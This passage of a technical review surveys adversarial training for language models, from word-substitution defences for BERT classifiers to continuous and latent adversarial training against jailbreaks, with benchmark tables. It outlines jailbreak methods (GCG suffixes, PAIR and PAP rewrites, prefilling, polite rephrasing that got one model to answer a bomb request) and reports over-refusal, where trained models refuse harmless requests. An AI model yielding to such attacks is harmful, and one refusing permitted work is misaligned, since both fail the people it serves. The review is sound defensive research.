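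Several swaps require an even larger radius. If an attacker replaces n words and each embedding moves a distance d, the perturbation of the whole text has length d√n. Thirteen swaps of length 0.63 produce a perturbation of length about 2.3.

The attacker's own settings don't give a suitable radius either. *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (2022) explains that researchers usually define a word's synonyms as its nearest neighbours in a separate, published set of word vectors, adjusted so that neighbours are synonyms. The classifier has its own embeddings, where the same words may be further apart.

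*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports the distance from each of the 30,522 token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT, to its nearest neighbour. In the max norm, the median distance is 0.106 and the smallest is 0.030. A token's synonyms are at least as far away as its nearest neighbour, and often further. The paper uses radii of 0.001 to 0.002, which are too small to reach any other token, and states that they do not model word substitutions.

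The Euclidean distance between two embeddings is never smaller than the max-norm distance and is usually much larger. If the 128 coordinate differences between two BERT-tiny embeddings are roughly normally distributed, a largest difference of 0.106 implies a Euclidean distance of around 0.4. FreeLB's best radii were between 0.15 and 0.6 on most tasks, and 0.01 on one. Each radius limits the perturbation of the whole text, so at BERT-tiny's scale even the largest would allow only one or two swaps. The comparison is rough because FreeLB used larger models with different embeddings.

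This rules out a guarantee, but training in a small ball could still help because it pushes the decision boundary away from the original embeddings, which may leave some synonyms on the correct side.

### A benchmark of word-substitution attacks

Earlier defences were hard to compare because each paper set its own rules for the attacker. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, tested ten existing defences and a new one on BERT under common rules. They used IMDB and AG News, a collection of short news articles in four categories. Their main attacks were TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack. Each looks for the words that most affect the prediction, then tries replacements that lower the classifier's confidence in the right label. BERT-Attack gets its replacements from a BERT model, which takes the context into account.

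Four rules limited the attacks:

- The edited text had to have a similarity of at least 0.84 to the original, as measured by a separate sentence encoder.
- Each word had at most 50 candidate replacements.
- The attacker could change at most 30% of the words in AG News and 10% in IMDB. For texts of average length, this allows about 13 and 20 changes.
- The number of queries to the classifier could not exceed 50 times the number of words.

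Li and colleagues also gave attackers and defenders different synonym lists, since a defender can't control which words an attacker uses. They measured clean accuracy on the full test sets and accuracy under attack on 1,000 random test texts. The table shows results for two of the attacks.

| Training | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
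|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Adversarial texts added | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| PGD on embeddings | 94.7% | 24.8% | 39.4% | 93.2% | 26.0% | 21.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 39.3% | 91.5% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 49.5% | 92.3% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
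| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

SAFER averages the classifier's predictions over copies of the text with random synonym swaps, and RanMASK does the same with randomly hidden words. Adding adversarial texts to the training data requires the defender to know the attack in advance.

Ordinary FreeLB raised accuracy under attack in every case and slightly improved accuracy on clean text. Its benefits therefore extend beyond perturbed embeddings to real edits. But TextFooler still reduced accuracy to about 30% on both datasets, which is far too low for a defence.

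### FreeLB++ searches further

FreeLB++, the new method in the benchmark, removes FreeLB's limit on the perturbation and takes more search steps, with 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB. Since t steps of length α can add at most tα to the perturbation, the number of steps now determines how far the search can go.

To separate the effect of the radius, Li and colleagues varied it on AG News.

| Method | Radius | Clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
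|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.01 | 94.9% | 21.8% | 31.5% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 95.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| PGD | 1 | 95.2% | 45.2% | 45.3% |
| FreeLB | 0.01 | 95.4% | 30.5% | 43.6% |
| FreeLB | 0.1 | 95.5% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| FreeLB | 1 | 94.9% | 45.8% | 42.5% |

Removing the limit gave exactly the same results as a radius of 1, presumably because the perturbations never grew longer than that. A larger radius clearly helped both methods under TextFooler, but it did not help FreeLB under BERT-Attack. In the main comparison, FreeLB++ also scored slightly below ordinary FreeLB under BERT-Attack, 41.8% against 43.9%, though with 1,000 test texts this difference could easily be chance. Even so, the extra robustness to TextFooler did not carry over to BERT-Attack on this dataset. On IMDB, FreeLB++ had the highest accuracy under all three attacks.

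The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. Li and colleagues describe 0.01 as a typical FreeLB radius, but Zhu and colleagues used it for only one task and chose at least 0.15 for the others. The benchmark's result for ordinary FreeLB is close to its result for a radius of 0.01, so FreeLB with the larger radii Zhu and colleagues usually chose might have been a stronger baseline.

For both methods without a limit, clean accuracy peaked at five search steps, while attacked accuracy peaked at 30 for FreeLB++ and ten for PGD. Li and colleagues suggest that a short search explores too little of the space around a text, while a very long one produces examples that no longer resemble it. A 30-step search also requires about 30 times as many passes through the network as ordinary fine-tuning.

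The FreeLB++ paper does not report how far apart synonyms were in its BERT models. It is therefore unclear whether FreeLB++ works because its perturbations reach the embeddings of real substitute words or because it smooths the classifier over a wider area.

### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

Attacks on text can fail for reasons similar to gradient masking. TextFooler and similar attacks keep a word replacement if it lowers the classifier's probability for the correct label. If the classifier gives one label a probability of nearly 100% whatever the replacement, the attacker can't tell which replacements help.

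Li and colleagues saw this with SAFER. Its accuracy under TextFooler on AG News was 31.8% when it averaged its copies' output scores and 78.6% when it counted each copy's vote for a label, with the same classifier and clean accuracy. They attribute the difference to the lack of a good attack on voting systems and recommend averaging the scores in evaluations.

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) finds a related problem in single classifiers. Some training methods make a classifier so miscalibrated (its confidence doesn't match how often it is right) that attacks fail even though the classifier is no more robust. Adjusting the temperature, a number that divides all the output scores before they become probabilities, can make differences in confidence visible again without changing the predicted label. Tuning the temperature for the attack practically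 removed the apparent gains across several models, datasets and attacks. The 2021 benchmark did not include this check, so its figures for FreeLB++ and the other defences may be too high.

### Training regions built from synonyms

A defender who has a synonym list can replace the ball with a region that contains exactly those words. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, use the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains the embeddings of a word and all its synonyms. Every point in it is a weighted average

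v̂ = Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ, where wⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wⱼ = 1.

In the earlier example, the hull of "good" and "fine" is the line segment between them. It includes "fine", however far away it is, and leaves out "poor". Earlier work instead used the smallest box that contains both words and has sides parallel to the axes. This box also contains the corner (1, 0.6), where there is no word, and this unneeded space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The box's advantage is that a method called interval bound propagation can track it through the network and prove that no allowed swap changes the label.

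Dong and colleagues' method, ASCC (adversarial sparse convex combination), searches for the weights that most change the prediction, measured by KL divergence as in VAT. Most points in the hull are mixtures of words, so ASCC penalises the entropy of the weights during the search. This entropy is 0.69 for a 50/50 mixture of two words but 0.06 for a 99/1 mixture, so the penalty draws the perturbation towards a single real word. For a small convolutional network on IMDB, the penalty raised accuracy under PWWS, a greedy synonym attack, from 61.6% to 75.7%.

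The next table compares the regions for an LSTM on IMDB. The genetic attack evolves a population of edited texts over 40 rounds.

| Training region | Clean | Genetic attack | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 88.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Ball around each word | 84.6% | 20.1% | 11.7% |
| Box around synonyms | 76.8% | 64.7% | 59.6% |
| Convex hull (ASCC) | 82.5% | 79.0% | 77.1% |

The ball did far worse than the hull, even though Dong and colleagues tried radii from 0.1 to 1 and reported the best result. All the defences lowered clean accuracy here, and the drop was much larger on BERT. On BERT, ASCC raised accuracy under the genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.2% to 77.5%.

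Zhou, Zheng and colleagues had already trained on the same kind of hull in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020). Their method, DNE, draws random weights from a Dirichlet distribution, so the weights are positive and add to one. The distribution's settings control whether a typical draw is close to one word or to the average of them all. A gradient search then adjusts the weights to make the text harder to classify. At test time, DNE averages its predictions on 16 random versions of the text, giving more weight to confident predictions.

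DNE also extends the training hull to synonyms of synonyms. If an attacker replaces "good" with "fine", the classifier draws its random versions around "fine", whose synonyms may not be synonyms of "good". The larger hull brings these points into training. Removing this extension lowered IMDB accuracy under the strongest attack from 75.4% to 30.4%, and removing the gradient search instead lowered it to 40.8%. Accuracy on unaltered text changed by less than two points in either case.

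Hulls also change which embeddings the network learns. A point in the hull depends on the embeddings of all the synonyms, so each update can move them together, whereas a ball perturbation is added to the original word's embedding, so the update affects only that word. Dong and colleagues trained an ordinary LSTM on frozen embeddings from ASCC, with no other defence, and its accuracy under the genetic attack was 73.4%, compared with 7.9% with standard embeddings.

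Both papers let the defender train on the attacker's substitution lists, which is a major limitation of these results. In the 2021 benchmark, where the lists differed, ASCC and DNE had 28.2% and 28.7% accuracy under TextFooler on AG News, below ordinary FreeLB. Training with the attacker's list raised their accuracy to 39.0% and 44.9%, still below the 51.5% of FreeLB++. A hull covers expected synonyms very well, but the ball requires no list and was more useful against unexpected ones.

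### Perturbed embeddings or edited text?

Another option is to run a word-substitution attack during training and learn from the edited texts. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, compared this with perturbing embeddings. They trained BERT classifiers on IMDB and on MR, a set of shorter film reviews, and attacked them with four word-substitution methods. The table shows the average success rate of the four attacks, where lower is better.

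| Training | IMDB, clean accuracy | IMDB, attack success | MR, clean accuracy | MR, attack success | Training time, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.49% | 63.8% | 85.27% | 62.0% | 79 min |
| Back-translation | 93.44% | 41.6% | 84.96% | 56.5% | 211 min |
| Text edited by A2T | 92.59% | 59.5% | 83.58% | 56.1% | 1,601 min |
| Text edited by BERT-Attack | 92.63% | 52.6% | 84.61% | 56.1% | 1,495 min |
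| Embeddings, label-free | 93.24% | 71.4% | 86.49% | 61.5% | 163 min |
| Embeddings, PGD | 93.80% | 66.2% | 86.59% | 60.5% | 158 min |

PGD on embeddings gave the best clean accuracy on both datasets but hardly any robustness. On IMDB it made the attacks more successful on average. Training on edited text made the classifiers more robust but less accurate, and took about nine times as long as training on perturbed embeddings. Altinisik and colleagues think accuracy falls because some edits change a review's meaning while training keeps the old label. Liu and colleagues suggested in 2020 that perturbed embeddings may stay closer to realistic data, which would help accuracy, but they did not test this.

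Altinisik and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that training on edited text is indispensable for robust language models. Back-translation, which paraphrases a text by translating it into another language and back, had by far the lowest attack success on IMDB, and it involves no adversary.

The conclusion about embeddings also covers only small perturbations, with a Euclidean radius of 0.003, found in a three-step search. In BERT-tiny, the two closest tokens are ten times that radius apart. The test can't show what a larger radius would do, and Li and colleagues found large gains from one.

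The radius may not fully explain the disagreement. On IMDB, PGD on embeddings raised TextFooler's success rate from 80.6% to 94.7% in the 2022 study but lowered it from 88.8% to 72.3% in the 2021 benchmark. The two studies also used different attack rules, and neither paper reports how much its results varied between training runs.

Measured resistance also depends on the attack. In the 2022 study, the same PGD training on IMDB reduced A2T's success rate from 59.5% to 43.0% but increased TextFooler's. A2T picks the words to replace by the size of the loss gradient at their embeddings, which this training tends to shrink, while TextFooler picks them by how much the classifier's score changes when they are removed. Some of the apparent resistance to A2T may therefore be a form of gradient masking.

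*Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) still uses FreeLB as a baseline defence with its original settings, which are radii from 0.15 to 0.6 and three search steps. The results for FreeLB++ suggest that a longer search without the radius limit would be a stronger baseline against word substitutions.

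## Can perturbed embeddings make chat models safer?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but users can often get around the refusal with an altered prompt, called a jailbreak. The new goal of adversarial training is to make models refuse jailbreaks too. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful reply. A model that refused everything would score a perfect zero, so researchers also need to measure how well a model handles ordinary requests.

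Most attacks in these experiments are one of two types. Suffix attacks, such as GCG, add a string of tokens to the end of the request. Rewriting attacks, such as PAIR, TAP, PAP and AutoDAN, reword the request.

One defence is to run an attack during training and teach the model to refuse the prompts the attack produces. R2D2, an early method of this kind, trains on GCG suffixes. It is slow because GCG's search runs the model on many candidate replacement tokens, which takes about 2,570 forward and backward passes per training example. Continuous adversarial training perturbs the token embeddings instead, and needs only ten gradient steps, or 20 passes.

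### Choosing between a safe reply and a harmful one

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, asked whether a model trained on perturbed embeddings would also resist real jailbreaks. Each of their training examples has a harmful request x, a harmful reply ŷ and a safe reply y, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." The inner search looks for the perturbation that makes the harmful reply most likely:

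δ = the maximiser of log p(ŷ | x + δ), with ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every token i.

This search looks for a perturbation that makes a particular wrong answer more likely, whereas the methods for classifiers look for one that makes the right answer less likely. The radius also applies to each token separately, while FreeLB's applies to the whole text. For models with seven billion parameters, Xhonneux and colleagues set the radius to 0.05 to 0.075 times the average length of the model's embeddings. No other token's embedding is likely to be that close, so any resistance to rewritten prompts must come from a broader change in the model.

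Their main method, CAT, then adjusts the weights to minimise

average over harmful requests of [ −log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ) ] + average over ordinary requests of [ −log p(v | u) ].

The first term falls as the safe reply becomes more likely under the perturbation, and the second falls as the harmful reply becomes less likely. The third term, the utility loss, trains the model to give a good answer v to an ordinary request u. Without it, the model could lower the first two terms by refusing every request. CAT uses seven ordinary examples for every harmful one and gives the first two terms half the weight of the third.

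The second term has no lower limit, because the logarithm of a probability keeps falling as the probability approaches zero. In early experiments this term came to dominate training, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore added cut-offs, past which the first two terms have almost no effect on training.

### Training on preferences without ordinary data

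The second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary requests. It adapts preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one reply over another while staying close to the original model. Let p₀ be the original model's probabilities. CAPO computes

h = log [ p(y | x + δ) / p₀(y | x) ] − log [ p(ŷ | x + δ) / p₀(ŷ | x) ]

and penalises the squared difference between h and a target, 1/(2β). In the main experiments β was 0.25, which makes the target 2. The model reaches it when the ratio of the safe reply's probability to the harmful one's, under attack, is e² or about 7.4 times the original model's ratio without an attack. Going beyond the target raises the loss again, so the model gains nothing from making refusals ever more likely. The original model always receives the unperturbed prompt, because perturbing its input as well made training unstable.

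### How well the training carried over to real prompts

Xhonneux and colleagues attacked each model on 40 requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, so each successful attack adds 2.5 percentage points to the attack success rate. MMLU is a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and in MT-Bench another model rates open-ended answers out of ten. The last column gives the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered.

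| Model and training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 60.3% | 7.28 | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 56.7% | 5.51 | 99% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 61.7% | 5.74 | 42.5% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 54.3% | 6.74 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 50.7% | 5.81 | 100% |
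| Phi-3-mini, original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 69.4% | 8.14 | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 67.3% | 7.39 | 65% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 67.2% | 7.53 | 90% |

Training on perturbed embeddings clearly helped against attacks that use real text. It consistently protected against GCG, but PAIR still succeeded on 77.5% of requests to Mistral-7B, and CAT left PAIR's success rate on Phi-3-mini unchanged. CAPO stopped all three attacks on Phi-3-mini. On the smaller Gemma-2B, it did slightly better than CAT against PAIR but worse against GCG. MT-Bench scores fell in every row, by up to 1.8 points.

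The preference training needed the perturbation to protect against GCG. When Xhonneux and colleagues left it out, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points on Gemma-2B and rose by 2.5 points on Phi-3-mini. Replacing the ten-step search with a single large step lowered the rate on Gemma-2B by 62.5 points, at least as much as the full search did, but reduced accuracy on multiple-choice tests somewhat more. The researchers did not try random noise of the same size, so it is unclear how much searching for the worst direction helps.

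They also checked for gradient masking by removing the limit on the perturbation. The unlimited attack broke every model, as expected without gradient masking. Across Gemma models, loss under continuous attack had a 0.99 correlation with loss under GCG, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because the published p-value of 0.0075 implies that the calculation used only about four models.

Over a full training run, R2D2 needs about 166 million passes, compared with 553,000 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. The paper's claim of 299 times less computation comes from comparing CAPO with R2D2. The saving in money is smaller. *MixAT* (2025) estimates that training a model of this size costs $192 with R2D2 and $20 with CAT, a factor of about ten. The saving in money is probably smaller largely because a graphics processor can run many of GCG's trial passes in parallel.

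### Refusing to tell a story

R2D2's low score on harmless requests exposed a flaw in how researchers had measured utility. Chat models normally receive a prompt inside a template, fixed text that marks where the user's turn and the model's turn begin. Researchers used the template in safety tests but not in standard tests such as MMLU, so a model could refuse almost everything in conversation and still score well on MMLU.

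The requests in the harmless set are phrased as commands, like those in HarmBench. R2D2's model refused "Tell me a story" but answered when the request began with "Could you please". The same words also got it to answer a request about building a bomb. The model had apparently learned to refuse partly because of how a request was phrased.

CAT reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. When Xhonneux and colleagues asked the models 5,700 MMLU questions inside the template, the original Zephyr-7B refused none, the CAT version refused 217 and R2D2 refused 308. On politely worded harmful requests, the success rate was 52.5% for the original, zero for CAT and 12.5% for R2D2. The true rates may be higher, because the researchers found several harmful answers that the automatic judge had marked as safe.

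### Perturbing the hidden layers

A language model turns its embeddings into a series of hidden states, one set per layer. Latent adversarial training adds the perturbation to these states. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* argues that later layers represent concepts more compactly than the input does, so a small perturbation there may trigger a failure that a search over inputs would miss. The paper does not assume that an attacker can alter these states directly.

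In that work the perturbation raises the loss on the right answer. The researchers trained classifiers this way and tested them on types of attack absent from training. They compared methods by how much each enlarged the area under a curve of the best available trade-offs between clean performance and robustness. On photographs, with 18 unfamiliar attacks, perturbing a late layer improved the area by 68% more than perturbing pixels did. The text task was to spot descriptions of people being injured, and the attacks were examples that people had written to fool a classifier. There, perturbing a hidden layer had an advantage of only 1.1% over perturbing embeddings. Random perturbations of the hidden layer sometimes did as well as adversarial ones.

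In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) gave the perturbation a target, as CAT does. They perturbed four layers at once, each with its own radius, to make a harmful reply more likely. They applied the perturbations only at the prompt's token positions, because the safe and harmful replies are different texts. Untargeted perturbations did about as well as targeted ones against some attacks and much worse against others.

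The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B. Refusal training uses the same safe and harmful replies but no perturbation. Prefilling is an attack in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply.

| Training | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 63.8% |
| Refusal training | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 63.9% |
| With perturbed embeddings and hidden layers | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 61.3% |

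Refusal training alone made the PAIR attack slightly more successful. Adding perturbations lowered every attack's success rate and reduced the MMLU score by 2.6 points, while the model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. This comparison adds perturbed embeddings and perturbed hidden layers together, so it can't separate their effects. A parallel experiment on Llama-2-7B also tested perturbed embeddings alone. Adding perturbed hidden layers improved average robustness further, and compliance with harmless requests was 96.2%, compared with 94.4% for embeddings alone. Training took over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours.

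Sheshadri and colleagues caution that their automatic judge was too strict in some cases, where most of the replies it marked as harmful were harmless. They also manually found prompts that still worked.

### What embeddings alone leave open

The *MixAT* researchers tested these methods against more rewriting attacks and found a large gap. They proposed to close it by moving the centre of the ball. CAT perturbs the embeddings of the original harmful request. MixAT first rewrites the request with one of the 40 persuasion strategies of PAP and then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten version:

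allowed inputs = { x′ + δ : x′ is a rewriting of x, ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε }.

By default, half of the training batches start from rewritten requests and half from the originals. Rewriting costs less than a dollar per training run, and the gradient search explores embeddings near each new wording.

The researchers also introduced a stricter measure, which counts a request as a failure if at least one of the attacks works. This is closer to a real attack, since an attacker can try several methods. The next table gives results for Zephyr-7B on 40 HarmBench requests. For XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to look harmful, it shows the share that the model answered. MT-Bench scores are out of 100 here.

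| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Human-written jailbreaks | At least one attack | XSTest | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 61.4 |
| R2D2 | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0% | 45.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% | 50.2 |
| CAT | 40.0% | 42.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% | 55.5 |
| Rewritten requests only | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% | 54.1 |
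| MixAT | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% | 54.3 |
| MixAT with GCG suffixes | 0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% | 54.6 |

CAT is weak against rewritten requests, because a new wording moves the prompt far outside the ball. Training only on rewritten requests leaves the model open to suffixes instead. Combining the two kinds of training worked far better than either alone, but the results depended on how they were combined. In a variant called DualAT, the model sees rewritten requests and perturbed embeddings in separate batches. Across different mixing ratios, at least one attack succeeded on 15% to 72.5% of requests with DualAT, compared with 5% to 22.5% for MixAT.

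MixAT cost about $11 to train on Zephyr-7B, less than CAT, mainly because it ran for 300 steps rather than CAT's 760. Adding GCG suffixes to a tenth of the training examples raised the cost to about $80. The attacks also need to be updated as the model changes during training. When the researchers generated them all in advance on the original model, the at-least-one rate rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr-7B and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama-3-8B.

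MixAT still worked on Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model in these studies. At least one attack succeeded on 82.5% of requests after CAT and on 7.5% after MixAT. But both methods sharply reduced the share of XSTest requests that the model answered, from 98.8% to 42.0% with CAT and 47.2% with MixAT. MixAT also lowered the MT-Bench score from 85.4 to about 70. Scores on ARC and MMLU, the multiple-choice tests, barely fell.

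Over-refusal of this size may be avoidable. On Zephyr-7B, a version of MixAT that started every batch from rewritten requests answered 93.6% of XSTest, with an at-least-one rate of 12.5%, though it also complied with 7.5% of plain harmful requests. But this was a single run, and how often a model refuses harmless requests can vary widely between runs even when its safety score doesn't. Three runs of ordinary MixAT that differed only in their random seed answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of XSTest, all with an at-least-one rate of 12.5%.

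Latent adversarial training had mixed results in the same evaluation. On the Llama-3-8B model that Sheshadri and colleagues released, at least one attack succeeded on 40.0% of requests, down from 90.0% for the original model. The rate was 67.5% when the MixAT researchers trained their own version with the published code. On Zephyr-7B, one setting gave almost no protection, and another lowered the MMLU score to 22.9%, about the level of guessing. The MixAT researchers were tuning a competing method, so their results may not show it at its best, but they suggest that it is hard to tune.

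### How much can 40 requests show?

Only GCG and human-written jailbreaks succeeded against MixAT on the 40 test requests for Zephyr-7B. With no successes on 40 requests, the true rate for the other attacks combined could still be as high as about 7%. The researchers repeated the attacks that need less compute on all 240 of HarmBench's requests that don't involve copyright, and the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded rose from zero to 6.7%. They consider the smaller set a good proxy for the full one. That seems fair for ranking the methods, since CAT's rate on the larger set was 56.2%, but the zero rate on the smaller set clearly overstated MixAT's safety.

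Testing on a different set of requests can change the results more. PAIR succeeded against R2D2 on 7.5% of HarmBench requests but on 87.5% of 40 harmful requests from XSTest. R2D2 was trained on requests in HarmBench's style, so its resistance may depend partly on that style.

The attacks themselves involve chance. Three runs of PAIR against the same released CAT model had success rates of 42.5%, 17.5% and 5.0%. Xhonneux and colleagues had reported 10% for CAT on Zephyr-7B, which lies within this range. A successful prompt remains usable, so an attacker needs only the best of several runs. Drawing several replies to the same prompt also helps the attacker. The MixAT researchers drew ten replies to each harmful prompt from their Llama-3-8B model. As they increased the randomness of the replies, the average rate of harmful answers hardly changed, but the chance of at least one harmful answer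 among the ten rose.

The precision of the weights also affected the results. Most of these experiments stored the weights in four bits to save memory. When the researchers trained and tested Zephyr-7B without this rounding, the at-least-one rate rose from 67.5% to 90.0% for CAT and from 15.0% to 22.5% for MixAT.

### A theory for linear transformers

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, studied why a perturbation that matches no text would protect against attacks made of text. They used a transformer with one attention layer and no nonlinear functions, which is simple enough for a proof. Each prompt contains N examples of a linear regression problem, each pairing an input vector with its correct output. The prompt ends with a new input, and the model has to predict its output.

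An embedding matrix W first multiplies each input vector. In training, the adversary perturbs the resulting embeddings of the examples by up to ε each. In testing, the adversary changes the inputs themselves, moving the last M examples by up to ρ each, as a stand-in for a suffix attack. The proof thus links training in one space to an attack in another:

test error ≤ C₁ · (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σᵢ σᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + C₂.

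C₁ and C₂ are constants that the proof doesn't specify. The σᵢ are the singular values of W, which measure how much the matrix stretches vectors along different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. A larger training radius ε shrinks the fraction, which lowers the limit on the error.

Suppose W has singular values 3 and 1. With ε = 1 the fraction is (81 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 41, and with ε = 2 it falls to 82/17, or about 4.8. Evening out the singular values also helps. If both are 2, the fraction with ε = 1 is 32/17, or about 1.9.

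The result supports the idea behind CAT, but it is far from explaining chat models. It gives only an upper limit on the error, and reducing that limit need not reduce the error. Because the original training problem has no convenient solution, Fu and Wang also solve a substitute whose loss is never smaller than the original's. In their formula for the trained model, if W is held fixed and the radius becomes very large, the prediction shrinks towards zero for every prompt. Such a model is perfectly stable but useless, much like a chat model that refuses everything, and the bound obscures this loss of usefulness by absorbing it into C₂. The formula also has the scaling loophole, because multiplying W by ten has the same effect as dividing the radius by ten.

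### ER-CAT and its regulariser

Fu and Wang turned the part about singular values into a training method. ER-CAT adds to CAT's loss the penalty

β · Σᵢ (σᵢ − σ̄)²,

where σ̄ is the average singular value of the model's embedding matrix. In the example above, the sum is 2 for singular values of 3 and 1, and zero when both are 2. The penalty added between 9% and 36% to the training time.

They tested six models on 100 harmful requests with six attacks, four that add a suffix to the prompt and two that rewrite it. They tried each jailbreak prompt five times. The table shows success rates averaged over the six attacks. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval, the same test used for NEFTune, but with a different judge model and a correction for length.

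| Model | Attack success, CAT | Attack success, ER-CAT | Win rate, original | Win rate, CAT | Win rate, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 7.6% | 10.9% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.9% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 12.4% | 5.7% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1% | 2.5% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 9.0% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
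| Gemma-2B | 6.1% | 6.3% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT gives a better trade-off between robustness and usefulness than CAT. It was clearly more useful on Vicuna-7B and clearly more robust on Llama-2-7B. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, it was much less useful and no more robust on average, and on Gemma-2B it made little difference. The drop in usefulness from the original models is larger than most differences between the two methods. Mistral-7B won 91% of comparisons before this training and at most 29% after it, a loss that multiple-choice tests would probably have missed.

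It is also unclear that the penalty caused the gains. Fu and Wang gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.5 in CAT but 0.1 in ER-CAT. That change alone could make a model more useful and less robust, which is the pattern seen with Vicuna-7B. They also varied the penalty's strength β from 0.2 to 1.0 and report, with some surprise, that the results changed little. GCG's success rate stayed between 14.2% and 18.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. For Vicuna-7B it ranged from 12.0% to 30.0%, but without a consistent trend. They suggest that their optimiser rescales the gradients, which cancels much of the effect of β. It is equally plausible that the penalty does little and the lower adversarial weight accounts for most of the gains. A run with that weight and no penalty would help decide between these explanations, but they do not report one.

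### Giving the hardest prompts more weight

CAT, CAPO and MixAT all average the adversarial loss over the training examples, so a few prompts that still defeat the model can disappear among many that don't. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, changed only this step. Their method, WARDEN, trains on the least favourable reweighting of the examples, subject to a limit on its KL divergence from equal weights. Apart from a term that enforces the limit, the average loss becomes

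τ · log( average of exp(Lᵢ/τ) ),

where Lᵢ is the adversarial loss on example i. Each example's share of the gradient is then proportional to exp(Lᵢ/τ). If three prompts have a loss of 1 and a fourth has a loss of 4, the fourth gets 38% of the weight with τ = 5 and 87% with τ = 1, compared with 25% in an ordinary average.

WARDEN can learn τ along with the model or compute the best value at every step. On Mistral-7B with CAPO, computing τ at each step cut the average success rate of four attacks from 44.1% with equal weights to 20.6%, and average utility barely changed. With a fixed τ, the success rate in one setting was 53.6%, worse than with equal weights. Allowing too much reweighting also made the model less robust, possibly because a few extreme examples then dominated training.

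Some of the other gains came from refusing more requests. On Zephyr-7B with CAPO, WARDEN lowered the average attack success rate from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless requests the model answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. On Llama-3-8B with CAT, one version of WARDEN lowered the attack success rate to zero, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 100% to 65%. Zhang and colleagues describe the Llama-3 result as the main exception to a generally good trade-off, although the loss on Zephyr-7B was larger. WARDEN did better with MixAT on Llama-3-8B, lowering GCG's success rate from 12.5% to 5% without increasing refusals.

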